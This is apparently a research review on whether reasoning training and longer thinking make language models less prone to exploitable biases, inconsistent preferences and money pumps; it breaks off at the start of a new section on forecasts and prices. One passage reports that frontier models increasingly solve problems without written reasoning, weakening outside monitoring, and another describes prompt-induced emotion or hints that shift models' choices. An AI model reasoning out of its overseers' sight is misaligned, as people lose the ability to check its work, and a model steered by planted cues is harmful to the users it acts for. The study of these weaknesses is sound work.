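# Whether reasoning training and longer thinking reduce exploitable judgment errors in language models

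## What are exploitable judgment errors, and why might reasoning training remove them?

Reasoning models are large language models that write out their working at length before they answer. Developers create them through reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker rewards correct answers, mostly in mathematics and code. Two well-known early examples are OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025). These models do much better than their predecessors on problems with a known answer, and often improve further when they think for longer.

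People use language models for judgment questions, such as what to bid for a house, which supplier to choose, or how likely a merger is to go through. Models make systematic mistakes on such questions, and anyone who knows the direction of a mistake in advance can exploit it. Reasoning training has improved models' algebra, but the evidence on whether it also reduces these mistakes is mixed. Some of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish between different kinds of mistake and different meanings of "more thinking".

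### Noise, bias and exploitable error

Two models value a house worth $300,000. The first gives $280,000 half the time and $320,000 the other half. The second gives $320,000 every time. Both are always off by $20,000, so they get the same score on a test that measures only the size of the error. But a seller would much rather deal with the second, because it always overvalues the house.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases in language models with a standard formula, error = bias² + variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. The first model's error is all variance, and the second's is all bias. On a multiple-choice test, a biased model tends to pick one particular wrong option, while a high-variance model tends to pick inconsistently.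 A single wrong answer could come from either, so Hägele and colleagues ask a model each question at least 30 times.

Measuring this kind of bias requires a right answer, and many choices have none. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) avoids this problem by defining bias as a systematic shift in answers caused by a feature that should not matter to the question. Each test scenario comes in two versions with the same relevant information, but one adds something that should make no difference, such as an arbitrary number. The score is the shift in the average answer between the two versions, divided by the length of the answer scale. For example, if the average moves from option 5 to option 7 on an 11-point scale, which is 10 steps long, the score is 2/10, or 0.2. The score is positive if people tend to shift in the same direction and negative if they tend to shift in the opposite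 direction.

A judgment can be an error under one definition but not the other. A model that values the house at $320,000 whatever the listing contains is consistently wrong, but Kraishan's score for it would be zero because no irrelevant feature changes its answer. The score measures susceptibility to irrelevant features, not whether either answer is accurate.

An exploitable judgment error is a systematic, predictable error that another party could use to gain at the expense of the model or its user. That party must be able to control, or at least observe, what triggers the error, and the answer must affect something of value. For example, if a purchasing assistant's answers drift towards any number in the documents it reads, a seller who writes those documents can profit from the drift. A model that favours 7 when asked for a random digit has an equally regular bias, but it harms nobody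 unless someone takes bets on the digit.

Some exploitable errors involve no wrong answer. The textbook case is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with inconsistent preferences certainly worse off, even though it finds each trade acceptable. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 each time to swap for the option it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay to swap A for C, C for B and B for A, ending up with A again and $3 less.

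1. A trader offers C in return for A and $1. The agent prefers C to A and accepts.
2. The trader offers B in return for C and $1. The agent prefers B to C and accepts.
3. The trader offers A in return for B and $1. The agent prefers A to B and accepts.

The agent now holds A again but has $3 less, and the trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money. Arbitrage similarly exploits inconsistent probabilities or prices, using a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens.

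An agent can be exploited this way only if its preferences stay fixed for the whole cycle, it has the authority to trade, and it doesn't notice that it has returned to where it started. None of its choices, such as preferring C to A, is a mistake on its own. The error is that its three preferences form a cycle, which an examiner who sees only one choice at a time can't detect.

Random error can also be exploited. If an agent's preference between A and B changes at random, and it will pay $1 for whichever it prefers at the moment, a trader can keep making offers, since a refused offer costs the trader nothing. The seller of the house could likewise keep asking the first model for a new valuation until it answers $320,000. Random error protects much less against a counterparty who can try many times and choose among the results than against one who gets a single try.

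### How reasoning training works

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, set out its procedure step by step. The simplest version produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that went straight from its pretrained base into reinforcement learning, with no human-written examples of reasoning in between. For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in DeepSeek's runs, each with its own reasoning. A program then compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs the submitted code against test cases. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does placing the reasoning between the required markers. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), turns each answer's reward into an "advantage":

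advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Each update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. The training method limits how far each update can shift the model.

If 2 of 8 answers in a group are correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58, so the advantages sum to zero across the group. If 6 of the 8 were correct, each correct answer would get +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, because the rarer outcome always gets the advantage of larger size. If all 8 are correct or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. *Supervised Reinforcement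 Learning* (2025) describes two later variants of this method. Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, which would make the advantages in the first example +0.75 and −0.25, and DAPO discards questions on which no sampled answer succeeds.

On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, this procedure raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers also grew much longer during training, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Its reasoning began to include checking earlier steps and trying other approaches.

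The reward does not depend on how the model reached its answer, so a muddled argument that ends on the right number earns the same accuracy reward as a sound one. Because the same advantage applies to the whole text, bad steps are reinforced as much as good ones. DeepSeek-AI deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained, hypothesising that human patterns of reasoning might limit the model. Training therefore penalises a judgment error only when it changes an answer that is checked. If no training question contains an asking price, the model is not penalised for being pulled towards one. It is not penalised for cyclic preferences either, because the checker grades each answer separately.

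### The selection argument and its rivals

There is nevertheless a serious argument that reasoning training can remove these errors. When a bias makes answers wrong, those answers earn below-average reward, so training makes whatever produced them less likely. This continues for as long as the bias causes wrong answers, even if developers don't know the bias exists.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, put the argument in exact form. They use "trait" for any measurable property of a model's answers and derive how the average level of a trait changes in one training step. For a trait that one can read off the answer itself, the result is

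change in trait level = Cov(ω, s)

where s is the amount of the trait in an answer and ω is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads under natural selection. A trait declines if the answers that show it lose probability relative to the rest, and it spreads if they gain, whether or not the reward has anything to do with the trait.

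Training on the group of 8 answers can work against a bias, strengthen it or have no direct effect on it, depending on which answers show it. Suppose 4 of the 8 do. If all 4 are wrong, their average advantage is −0.58, and training works against the bias. If 1 is correct and 3 are wrong, the bias is as common among the correct answers as among the wrong ones. The advantages then sum to 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding, and training has no direct effect on the bias. If both correct answers and 2 wrong ones show the bias, the average is +0.58, and training strengthens it.

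The equation is an identity that holds for any set of questions used to measure the trait, so it cannot predict the effects of training. If a model is trained only on algebra questions, how its probabilities change on a salary negotiation depends on how it generalises, and there are competing predictions about that.

One possibility is that the improvement transfers. On this view, the model learns general habits, such as rechecking a step or trying another approach, and applies them to estimates as well as equations. It should then show less bias even on questions unlike any in training, including choices with no answer key.

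A more cautious prediction is that reasoning training improves judgment only on the kinds of tasks whose answers were checked during training. DeepSeek-AI offers some support for this, reporting that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, after training only on reasoning tasks, performed poorly in broader areas such as writing and open-domain question answering. Training might improve a model's answers to probability puzzles, because they resemble mathematics and have right answers, without improving how it chooses between two job offers.

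The pessimistic prediction is that training adds errors of its own. Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each training question came with a hint such as "another person suggested D", except in one set of runs that had no hints. The hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. After 100 training updates, the researchers gave the model 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints, and measured how much its answers changed with the hint. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. Agreeing with the hint had been correct often enough during training to be reinforced.

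That result shows the mechanism working under conditions about as favourable to it as one could design. The model was weak at arithmetic, so following a hint that was right half the time beat guessing among four options. The researchers also planted the cue in the questions, and the prompt asked for a single letter, without the long reasoning that large models produce. We cannot infer from this how often ordinary mathematics and code problems contain such cues. But the result narrows the pessimistic prediction from "training may go wrong" to a concern about biases towards features that accompanied right answers during training.

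Each prediction could be true of a different bias. The same training run might make a model better at using base rates, leave its susceptibility to framing unchanged and make it worse at resisting hints. A single average over many biases could hide most of these changes.

### The analogy with human deliberation

The expectation that thinking helps comes largely from psychology. Dual-process theories attribute errors such as anchoring (the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate) to fast, associative judgment, and hold that slow, deliberate reasoning can override it. A reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its final answer, looks much like the slow process. Kraishan derives a testable prediction that, if the likeness is more than superficial, bias should shrink as the amount of thinking grows.

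Even in people, though, more effort does not reliably reduce these errors. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, paid 1,236 students in Nairobi for correct answers to well-known bias problems. The maximum bonus was about $1.30 for some students and $130 for others, more than a typical month's income in the group. The larger bonus raised response times by about 40%, but error rates did not change significantly in five of the six tasks, and across the tasks they remained between 40% and 90%. The exception was the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions with a tempting wrong answer, on which scores rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. A panel of 68 economists and students had expected performance to rise by 25% on average.

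One task suggests why. Of women screened at 40, 1% have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who do not. A woman who tests positive has about a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but people asked to estimate this tend to guess far too high. Someone who does not know how to combine the base rate with the test result gains little from thinking longer. Enke and colleagues interpret their results as showing that extra effort can reduce reliance on intuition, but that people did not know how to solve several of these problems.

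If this also applies to models, reasoning training and longer thinking may have different effects. Test-time thinking, the computation a model uses to reason when someone runs it, resembles effort, while reasoning training might supply the missing skill. Training could then improve a model's performance on the breast cancer problem while a larger thinking budget adds almost nothing, or the model could already have the skill but need the larger budget to apply it.

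### Separating training from thinking

Experimenters have several ways of pulling the two apart, and each lets something else in.

The most direct test of reasoning training compares a reasoning model with a sibling model, a non-reasoning model from the same family. Kraishan, for example, compares DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. But siblings differ in more than reasoning training. DeepSeek-AI trained the finished DeepSeek-R1 in four stages: training on some thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, reinforcement learning, supervised training that mixed in non-reasoning data, and a second round of reinforcement learning whose last 400 steps added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness reward came from a separate model trained on 66,000 comparisons between answers, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. DeepSeek-V3 judged each comparison four times, with the two answers in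 random order, to counter position bias, a preference for an option because of its place in a list. Any part of this process could be responsible for a difference in bias between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.

Switching thinking on and off within one model avoids that problem because the weights stay constant. But the model has already had the training in both conditions. If the switch makes no difference, training and thinking may both have no effect on the bias, or training may have already removed it from answers given without thinking. The way to switch thinking off also varies by developer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) could turn thinking off in Anthropic's Claude models. With open models such as DeepSeek-R1, they inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model went straight to its answer. OpenAI's o-series models offered no way to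 turn thinking off.

Experimenters can measure the effect of reasoning length more finely by limiting the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. For example, they might allow 1,024 tokens of reasoning, then 4,096, and look for a trend. Gema and colleagues combined such limits with instructions that ranged from "don't think" to "ultrathink", so the wording of the prompt changed along with the budget and may have affected the model's answers. They therefore ran another version that never mentioned a budget, in which they sampled five answers to each question, ranked them by length and compared accuracy across the ranks.

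When trace length varies naturally, long traces occur mostly on hard questions, so a comparison across questions will make longer thinking seem to go with worse answers even if it helps. Ranking answers by length within each question removes that confound, but the experimenter still hasn't set the lengths, and a trace may be long because the model had already gone wrong. The choice of design can even reverse the finding. Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median length and found that errors in the longer half were considerably more scattered, at about the same accuracy. When they raised the thinking budget instead, the share of error due to scatter fell.

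Finally, an experimenter can cut a trace short and make the model answer at once, or change a sentence and let the model resume. This is the only one of these designs that tests points within a single piece of reasoning, and it can show when the answer settled. But it is artificial, because in ordinary use a model seldom has to answer mid-thought or continue from words it did not write.

### Requested and actual thinking

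Another problem with token ceilings is that they are only requests, and overlooking this can spoil a study. In October 2026 Kraishan reported the results of 12,350 calls to seven models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The record of each call included the number of reasoning tokens the model actually used. The averages for the four reasoning models were as follows.

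| Model | Ceiling 0 | Ceiling 1,024 | Ceiling 4,096 | Ceiling 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within its token ceilings but used far fewer tokens than the higher ones allowed. Raising the ceiling eightfold increased its thinking by only about 42%. GPT-5.1 accepts only an effort level, so the service converted the three positive ceilings into the same setting, and the model used 116 to 118 tokens at each. Nothing enforced the ceiling for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Both models averaged more than a thousand reasoning tokens when told not to reason, and 79% of DeepSeek-R1's calls and 52% of Qwen3's exceeded the ceiling at the 1,024 setting.

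GPT-5.1 did the same amount of thinking at three different requested budgets, so someone who plotted its bias against the budget might conclude that extra thinking has no effect when the amount of thinking hadn't changed. Kraishan instead used the logged tokens and found no reliable fall in bias as they increased. For GPT-5.1, however, this still compares only no thinking with a little, and none of the four models averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any item. Gema and colleagues, who controlled length through prompts, likewise found only a modest correlation between the budget they requested and the amount of reasoning they got.

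Even the logged count of reasoning tokens now misses some of a model's thinking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that let outsiders monitor a model are weakening, including the need to write reasoning down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. For a model like that, a count of zero reasoning tokens no longer means that little reasoning took place, and an experiment that switches thinking off may be comparing written reasoning with unwritten reasoning.

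## Do reasoning models choose more consistently between options?

Researchers can test whether a model's choices are consistent without knowing which option is best. Economists usually test consistency against four axioms from expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. Thinking seems to make small models follow these axioms more closely, at least when they choose between sums of money. But researchers keep finding inconsistency on moral questions and other matters of value, including in models that reason before they answer.

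### The four axioms

An agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose an assistant prefers neither a job in Lisbon nor a job in Oslo. If it were indifferent, adding a $500 bonus to the Lisbon job would make it prefer Lisbon. If it still prefers neither job after the bonus is added, its preferences are incomplete.

Transitivity requires an agent who prefers A to B and B to C to also prefer A to C. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea violates it.

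Continuity requires that, when an agent ranks three outcomes from best to worst, it values some gamble between the best and the worst exactly as much as the middle one. For example, an agent that prefers $30 to $20 and $20 to $10 should give up a sure $20 for a gamble between $30 and $10 once the chance of $30 is high enough. An agent that refuses at every probability short of certainty violates continuity.

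Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when both are mixed with the same third outcome at the same probability. Many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, yet prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. These people violate independence, because the second pair is the first pair with a 75% chance of getting nothing mixed into each option, which reduces the 100% chance to 25% and the 80% chance to 20%.

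An agent that satisfies all four axioms behaves as if it gave every outcome a number, its utility, and chose the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.

### Which inconsistencies lead to a sure loss

Violations of independence allow a scheme similar to the money pump described earlier, which exploits a cycle of preferences. Suppose an agent with the preferences just described holds a ticket with a 25% chance of paying $3,000. A draw will eliminate three-quarters of the tickets, and each remaining ticket will then pay $3,000.

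1. Before the draw, a trader asks for the ticket and $1. In return the agent gets a ticket that enters the same draw and, if it survives, gives an 80% chance of $4,000. That is a 20% chance overall, which the agent prefers to what it has, so it accepts.
2. If the draw eliminates the ticket, the agent gets nothing and has lost $1.
3. If the ticket survives, the agent holds an 80% chance of $4,000. The trader offers a sure $3,000 in return for it and another $1, and the agent accepts.

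The original ticket would have paid nothing in the first case and $3,000 in the second, so the agent is $1 or $2 worse off whatever happens. The scheme works only on an agent that considers each offer on its own. An agent that looked ahead would see that it would later swap back, and would refuse the first trade.

Violating continuity creates no such loop. A seller could charge the agent a fortune to remove a tiny risk, but the risk would actually be removed.

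Completeness is the contested axiom. Writers on AI safety have long argued that an agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose strategies that are worse, by its own preferences, than others available to it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that no theorem proves this. The theorems people cite connect the axioms to expected utility, but do not show that an agent that breaks an axiom must lose anything. Thornley leaves open whether sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy all four axioms.

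In the example of the two jobs, the assistant cannot rank Oslo against Lisbon, with or without the bonus, but it prefers Lisbon with the bonus to Lisbon without. A trader might get it to swap Lisbon with the bonus for Oslo, and then Oslo for plain Lisbon, leaving it $500 worse off. Thornley answers that the assistant can follow a rule of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. It then refuses the second swap without having to rank Oslo against Lisbon.

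Defenders of the older argument reply that they need only the looser claim that an agent avoiding a particular way of wasting resources will have some matching kind of coherence. That seems right, but it means we learn little from a failed axiom test until someone identifies the loss it exposes the agent to.

Both defences, looking ahead and remembering refused options, depend on how a model is deployed. A model that receives each offer in a new conversation has no record of what it refused unless the surrounding software keeps one. Thinking might protect a model by making its preferences more consistent or by helping it notice a trap. The studies below mostly present each choice separately, so they test only whether thinking makes preferences more consistent.

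### Thinking and the axioms in small models

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It gave small open models a test for each axiom. The models included two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion parameters), in which the user can switch thinking on and off. The paper also compared the thinking version of Olmo 3 with its ordinary instruction-following version, but those two versions also differ in training.

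| Axiom | Questions | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The same choice twice, with the options in opposite orders, such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow | Declining to compare, or choosing differently in the two orders |
| Transitivity | All three pairs from a set of three options, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that costs one, and staying silent at the same cost | A cycle |
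| Continuity | A sure $20, or a gamble between $30 and $10, with the chance of $30 going from 0 to 100% in steps of five points | Switching between the two more than once |
| Independence | Two options, before and after mixing in the same third outcome | A reversed preference |

The score is the share of cases that satisfy the axiom. Thinking models scored consistently higher across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues plot these scores but do not tabulate them. They conclude that models without thinking often fail even basic requirements of rationality, and that economists should not fit utility functions to those models' choices.

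I would not read all of that gain as more coherent preferences.

In the continuity and independence tests, the model was told to maximise its monetary gain, so both can be solved by arithmetic. If p is the chance of $30, the gamble in the continuity test is worth 10 + 20p dollars on average, so a model that can calculate will switch once, at 50%, whatever its own preferences. The completeness test partly measures position bias, because a model that always picks the first option fails it. The transitivity test is better evidence about choices with no correct answer, because its prompt did not always include a goal.

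The published reasoning traces are also less coherent than the scores suggest. When asked to choose between $105 tomorrow and $100 today, Qwen3-8B concluded that the $105 was better at any realistic interest rate, went back and forth for several paragraphs, and then answered that it was indifferent. When offered $20 or $30, it reasoned that it should say "indifferent" because it could not receive money, but then chose the $30.

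### The fitted risk model

Tak and colleagues went on to measure what kind of preferences the models had. They offered a sure amount S, between $10 and $100, against a gamble that paid G with probability p and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected value, pG, was 5 to 15% above or below the sure amount. For example, a 40% chance of $55 is worth $22 on average, 10% more than a sure $20. They then fitted the model

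probability of gambling = σ(τ(pG − S) + b)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A large τ means that the choice flips sharply as soon as the gamble becomes worth more than the sure amount, and b captures a general liking for gambles.

With thinking on, Qwen3-4B switched from one option to the other almost exactly where their expected values were equal. Models without thinking often took the gamble at nearly the same rate regardless of its value.

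A fuller version of the model allows for two well-known human distortions. It replaces the amount x with a utility x^ρ, and the probability p with a weight

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

If ρ is below 1, each extra dollar counts for less than the one before. If α and β are both 1, the weight equals the true probability. With α at 0.65 and β at 1, the agent treats a 10% chance as about 18% and a 90% chance as about 79%. People tend to err in roughly the same way. For Qwen3-4B with thinking, ρ was close to 1 and the weights were close to the stated probabilities.

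The same model showed little loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Tak and colleagues offered it coin flips with a possible gain and a possible loss of $5 to $14 each, and estimated how many dollars of gain it needed to offset each dollar of loss. The estimate for the Qwen3 models with thinking was about one dollar. For several models without thinking, the estimates made no sense because they implied that larger losses made the model more likely to accept the bet.

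Other departures persisted when the models used thinking. Offered a $30 prize for drawing a red ball, Qwen3-4B strongly preferred an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls to an urn of 50 balls in unknown proportions. This ambiguity aversion was nearly total in most of the models, far stronger than is typical of people. The preference can be consistent on its own, since a model might suspect that the second urn holds fewer red balls. It becomes inconsistent if the model also avoids that urn when black wins, because red and black cannot both be in the minority. Someone could then buy the model's red and black tickets for the second urn for less than $30 in total, even though one of them is certain to pay $30.

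The prices that Qwen3-4B put on everyday objects are easier to exploit. With thinking on, it would pay up to $7.89 on average for items such as mugs and notebooks, but would sell the same items for as little as $5.17. If the model acted on these prices, a trader could make $2.72 a round by selling it an item and buying it back. People usually make the opposite error and ask more for an item they own than they would pay for it. They miss out on trades as a result, but a trader can't exploit them in this way. Tak and colleagues found that every model they tested would sell items for less than it would pay for them. They suggest that training models to be helpful makes them quote prices that seem fair to the other side.

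### Priming with fear

Even with thinking, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled when a prompt told it to act frightened. This held across the whole range of offers, however favourable the odds, and it rejected every coin flip. When told to act angry, it instead took gambles worth less than the sure amount. Tak and colleagues also added a "fear" or "anger" direction to the model's internal activations, which shifted its choices more gradually and left them sensitive to the size of the payoff.

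The frightened model's score on the axioms dropped only modestly, which makes some sense because an agent that always refuses to gamble can be perfectly consistent. Axiom tests therefore miss an important route to exploitation, because someone who can write part of the prompt may be able to change what the model prefers without making its preferences incoherent. Thinking may help the attacker. Tak and colleagues found that emotional steering was largely cosmetic for many tasks when thinking was off, but that models with thinking followed the induced emotion more faithfully.

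Much of this is instruction-following, though. In one trace, Qwen3-8B writes that the user wants it to pretend to be a frightened human, then tries to work out what such a person would choose. An alarming tone in a supplier's email, for example, may affect a model's choices less than an explicit request to role-play, but this experiment did not test that.

### Is maximising expected value the same as being rational?

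Tak and colleagues say that expected-utility theory prescribes maximising expected gains, but it does so only for an agent whose utility rises in proportion to money. An agent whose utility is the square root of the amount it receives would choose a sure $25 (utility 5) over a 50% chance of $64 (average utility 4), even though the gamble's expected payoff is $32. That agent satisfies all four axioms, and nobody can pump money out of it.

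An agent that maximises expected value is just as safe from a money pump, but can still do badly. If it can repeatedly stake everything on a bet with a 60% chance of doubling its money, it will do so every time, because each bet raises its expected wealth by 20%. After ten rounds, its expected wealth is about six times its starting wealth, but the chance that it has any money left is 0.6%. Tak and colleagues used stakes of $10 to $100, and being nearly risk-neutral is sensible for most people at that scale. Their result does not show that a thinking model would give good advice about someone's life savings.

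Consistency also leaves room for models to disagree. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and the standard deviation of that return. None of the models was thinking, and each had to answer with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster scored a portfolio as

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

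where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures dislike of risk. All twelve models were risk averse, with β ranging from about 0.003 for Qwen3-8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3, a model from the French company Mistral. Consider a portfolio with a 5% expected return and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 10% and 30%. On these estimates Qwen3-8B would choose the second and Ministral 3 the first. Neither choice is irrational, but a client who had not stated an attitude to risk would get whichever one the model happened to have.

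### Beliefs and preferences in older models

Before reasoning models became common, researchers had noticed that progress on questions with right answers did not carry over to preferences. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave sixteen classic psychology questions to twelve non-reasoning models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Ten questions were about beliefs, such as estimating a probability, and six were about preferences.

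One two-part preference question comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the first part, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a 50% chance of another $1,000 and a sure $500. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between a 50% chance of losing $1,000 and a sure loss of $500. In both parts, the gamble leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000, at equal odds, and the safe option leaves you with $1,500. Yet most people play safe in the first part and gamble in the second. Expected-utility theory allows either choice, but someone with a strict preference should make the same one twice. Bini and colleagues counted only playing safe both times as rational because they assumed rational agents dislike risk, so they would have counted a model that gambled both times as irrational even though its choices were consistent.

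Larger and newer models did better on belief questions but worse on preference questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions, while its predecessor, Gemini 1.0 Pro, did so on two. But on five of the six preference questions, most of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched the typical human error. Claude 3 Opus made the human error on four preference questions, and the older Claude 2 made it on one.

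Bini and colleagues offer two possible explanations, neither of which they tested. Training on human feedback may have pulled the models' preferences towards human ones, and more data and computing power may have helped the models answer statistical questions correctly. If both are right, reasoning training should help most with beliefs, since it rewards correct answers, and could leave human-like preferences in place.

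The researchers' attempts to correct the models with prompts had little success. Telling the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility raised rational answers by 4.3% on preference questions and 3.3% on belief questions. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not help. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid those mistakes, cut rational answers by about 29% on the three questions where they tried it. These models may have lacked the skill to apply the advice, so it is unknown whether a reasoning model would make better use of it.

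### Inconsistency that noise does not explain

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so an occasional cycle in their choices may be due to chance. Researchers therefore test how likely a model is to choose each option. Under the mildest standard, weak stochastic transitivity, a model that picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time must also pick A over C at least half the time.

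Models usually choose transitively between simple gambles. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, collected 60,000 one-token choices from ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, using gambles from earlier experiments on human transitivity. Only 11 of 600 statistical tests gave substantial evidence of intransitive choice, all in versions tuned for chat or instructions. After correcting for position bias, Buchanan and Foster likewise found that between 86% and 100% of the triples they could score in the portfolio choices were transitive, depending on the model. Models can therefore be fairly transitive about money without any thinking, so there is little room for thinking to make these choices more transitive.

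Those models did much worse on a different requirement, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is not the independence axiom above. Under this requirement, adding a third portfolio with a lower return and more risk than the other two should not change the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. Buchanan and Foster's index is 1 if the odds stay the same, and the models' averages ranged from 0.12 to 0.92. A score of 0.12 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15. The extra portfolio mostly changed how strongly a model favoured its choice and seldom changed which one it favoured, so a seller who added a decoy would gain only when the model was nearly indifferent.

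Models are far less consistent in their moral choices. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with reasoning switched off. They described violations of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness and physical care, and asked which violation was worse in each of the 21 possible pairs. Each model judged 12 sets of these pairs, which varied in the severity of the violations and the order of the options.

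Of the 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking under the mild standard. When Wasson and colleagues required the model to favour the higher-ranked option at least 90% of the time, only 8 did, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. Wasson and colleagues read each choice from the probabilities of the first token, so they could not test a model after it had deliberated, and they leave open whether deliberation would make its choices more consistent.

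*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) provides some evidence from seven open models. These include DeepSeek-R1 14B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and the thinking version of Olmo 3, which reasoned before answering, and ordinary models such as Qwen 2.5 14B. Each model compared every pair among 50 items in four areas: which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life.

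Chawla and colleagues used a stricter standard, strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 70% of the time. A model that picks A over C only 55% of the time falls short by 15 percentage points, even though its preferences contain no cycle that a money pump could exploit. A model that followed a single ranking, with the same kind of random noise for every item, would meet this standard apart from sampling error. In every model, the shortfalls were larger than such noise could explain, even with the wording and order of the options held fixed. Some shortfalls did involve cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

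In the moral dilemmas, reasoning models had both the smallest excess shortfall (GPT-OSS, at 0.026) and the largest (Olmo 3, at 0.092). DeepSeek made its 14B model by training a Qwen 2.5 model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, so it can be compared more closely with that Qwen model. The figures below give the typical shortfall beyond what noise would produce, so lower is better.

| Comparison | DeepSeek-R1 14B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
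|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Isotope half-lives | 0.021 | 0.055 |
| Jokes | 0.024 | 0.038 |
| Moral dilemmas | 0.078 | 0.039 |

The reasoning model was more consistent than the other model on facts and jokes, but about half as consistent on the moral dilemmas. This pattern is only suggestive, because it comes from one pair of models that differ in more than reasoning. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that writing out reasoning makes choices more consistent on every kind of question.

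Chawla and colleagues propose that a model holds several consistent rankings and switches between them from answer to answer. A model that uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often will pick A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Allowing for several rankings often improved their predictions of held-out choices. But when Wasson and colleagues tested the same idea on models' moral choices, only 13 of the 60 sets fitted any mixture of rankings. When they averaged each model's choices across all its sets, four of the five models fitted a mixture. Pooling can therefore make choices fit a mixture even when the individual sets do not, and Chawla and colleagues pooled choices across wordings and orders when they fitted their rankings.

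The explanation affects how easily a trader can exploit the model. If the model keeps one ranking for a whole conversation, a trader who stays within that conversation finds no cycle. But if the model draws a new ranking for every choice, the trader can keep making offers and wait for the model to accept some.

Whoever decides which comparisons the model makes can also exploit a cycle without any payment. Suppose a purchasing assistant prefers supplier A to B, B to C and C to A, and chooses by elimination. Someone who wants C to win can have it compare A with B first, and then the winner, A, with C. If it compared B with C first, B would win that round and then lose to A.

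## Can a trader profit from a model's inconsistent forecasts or prices?

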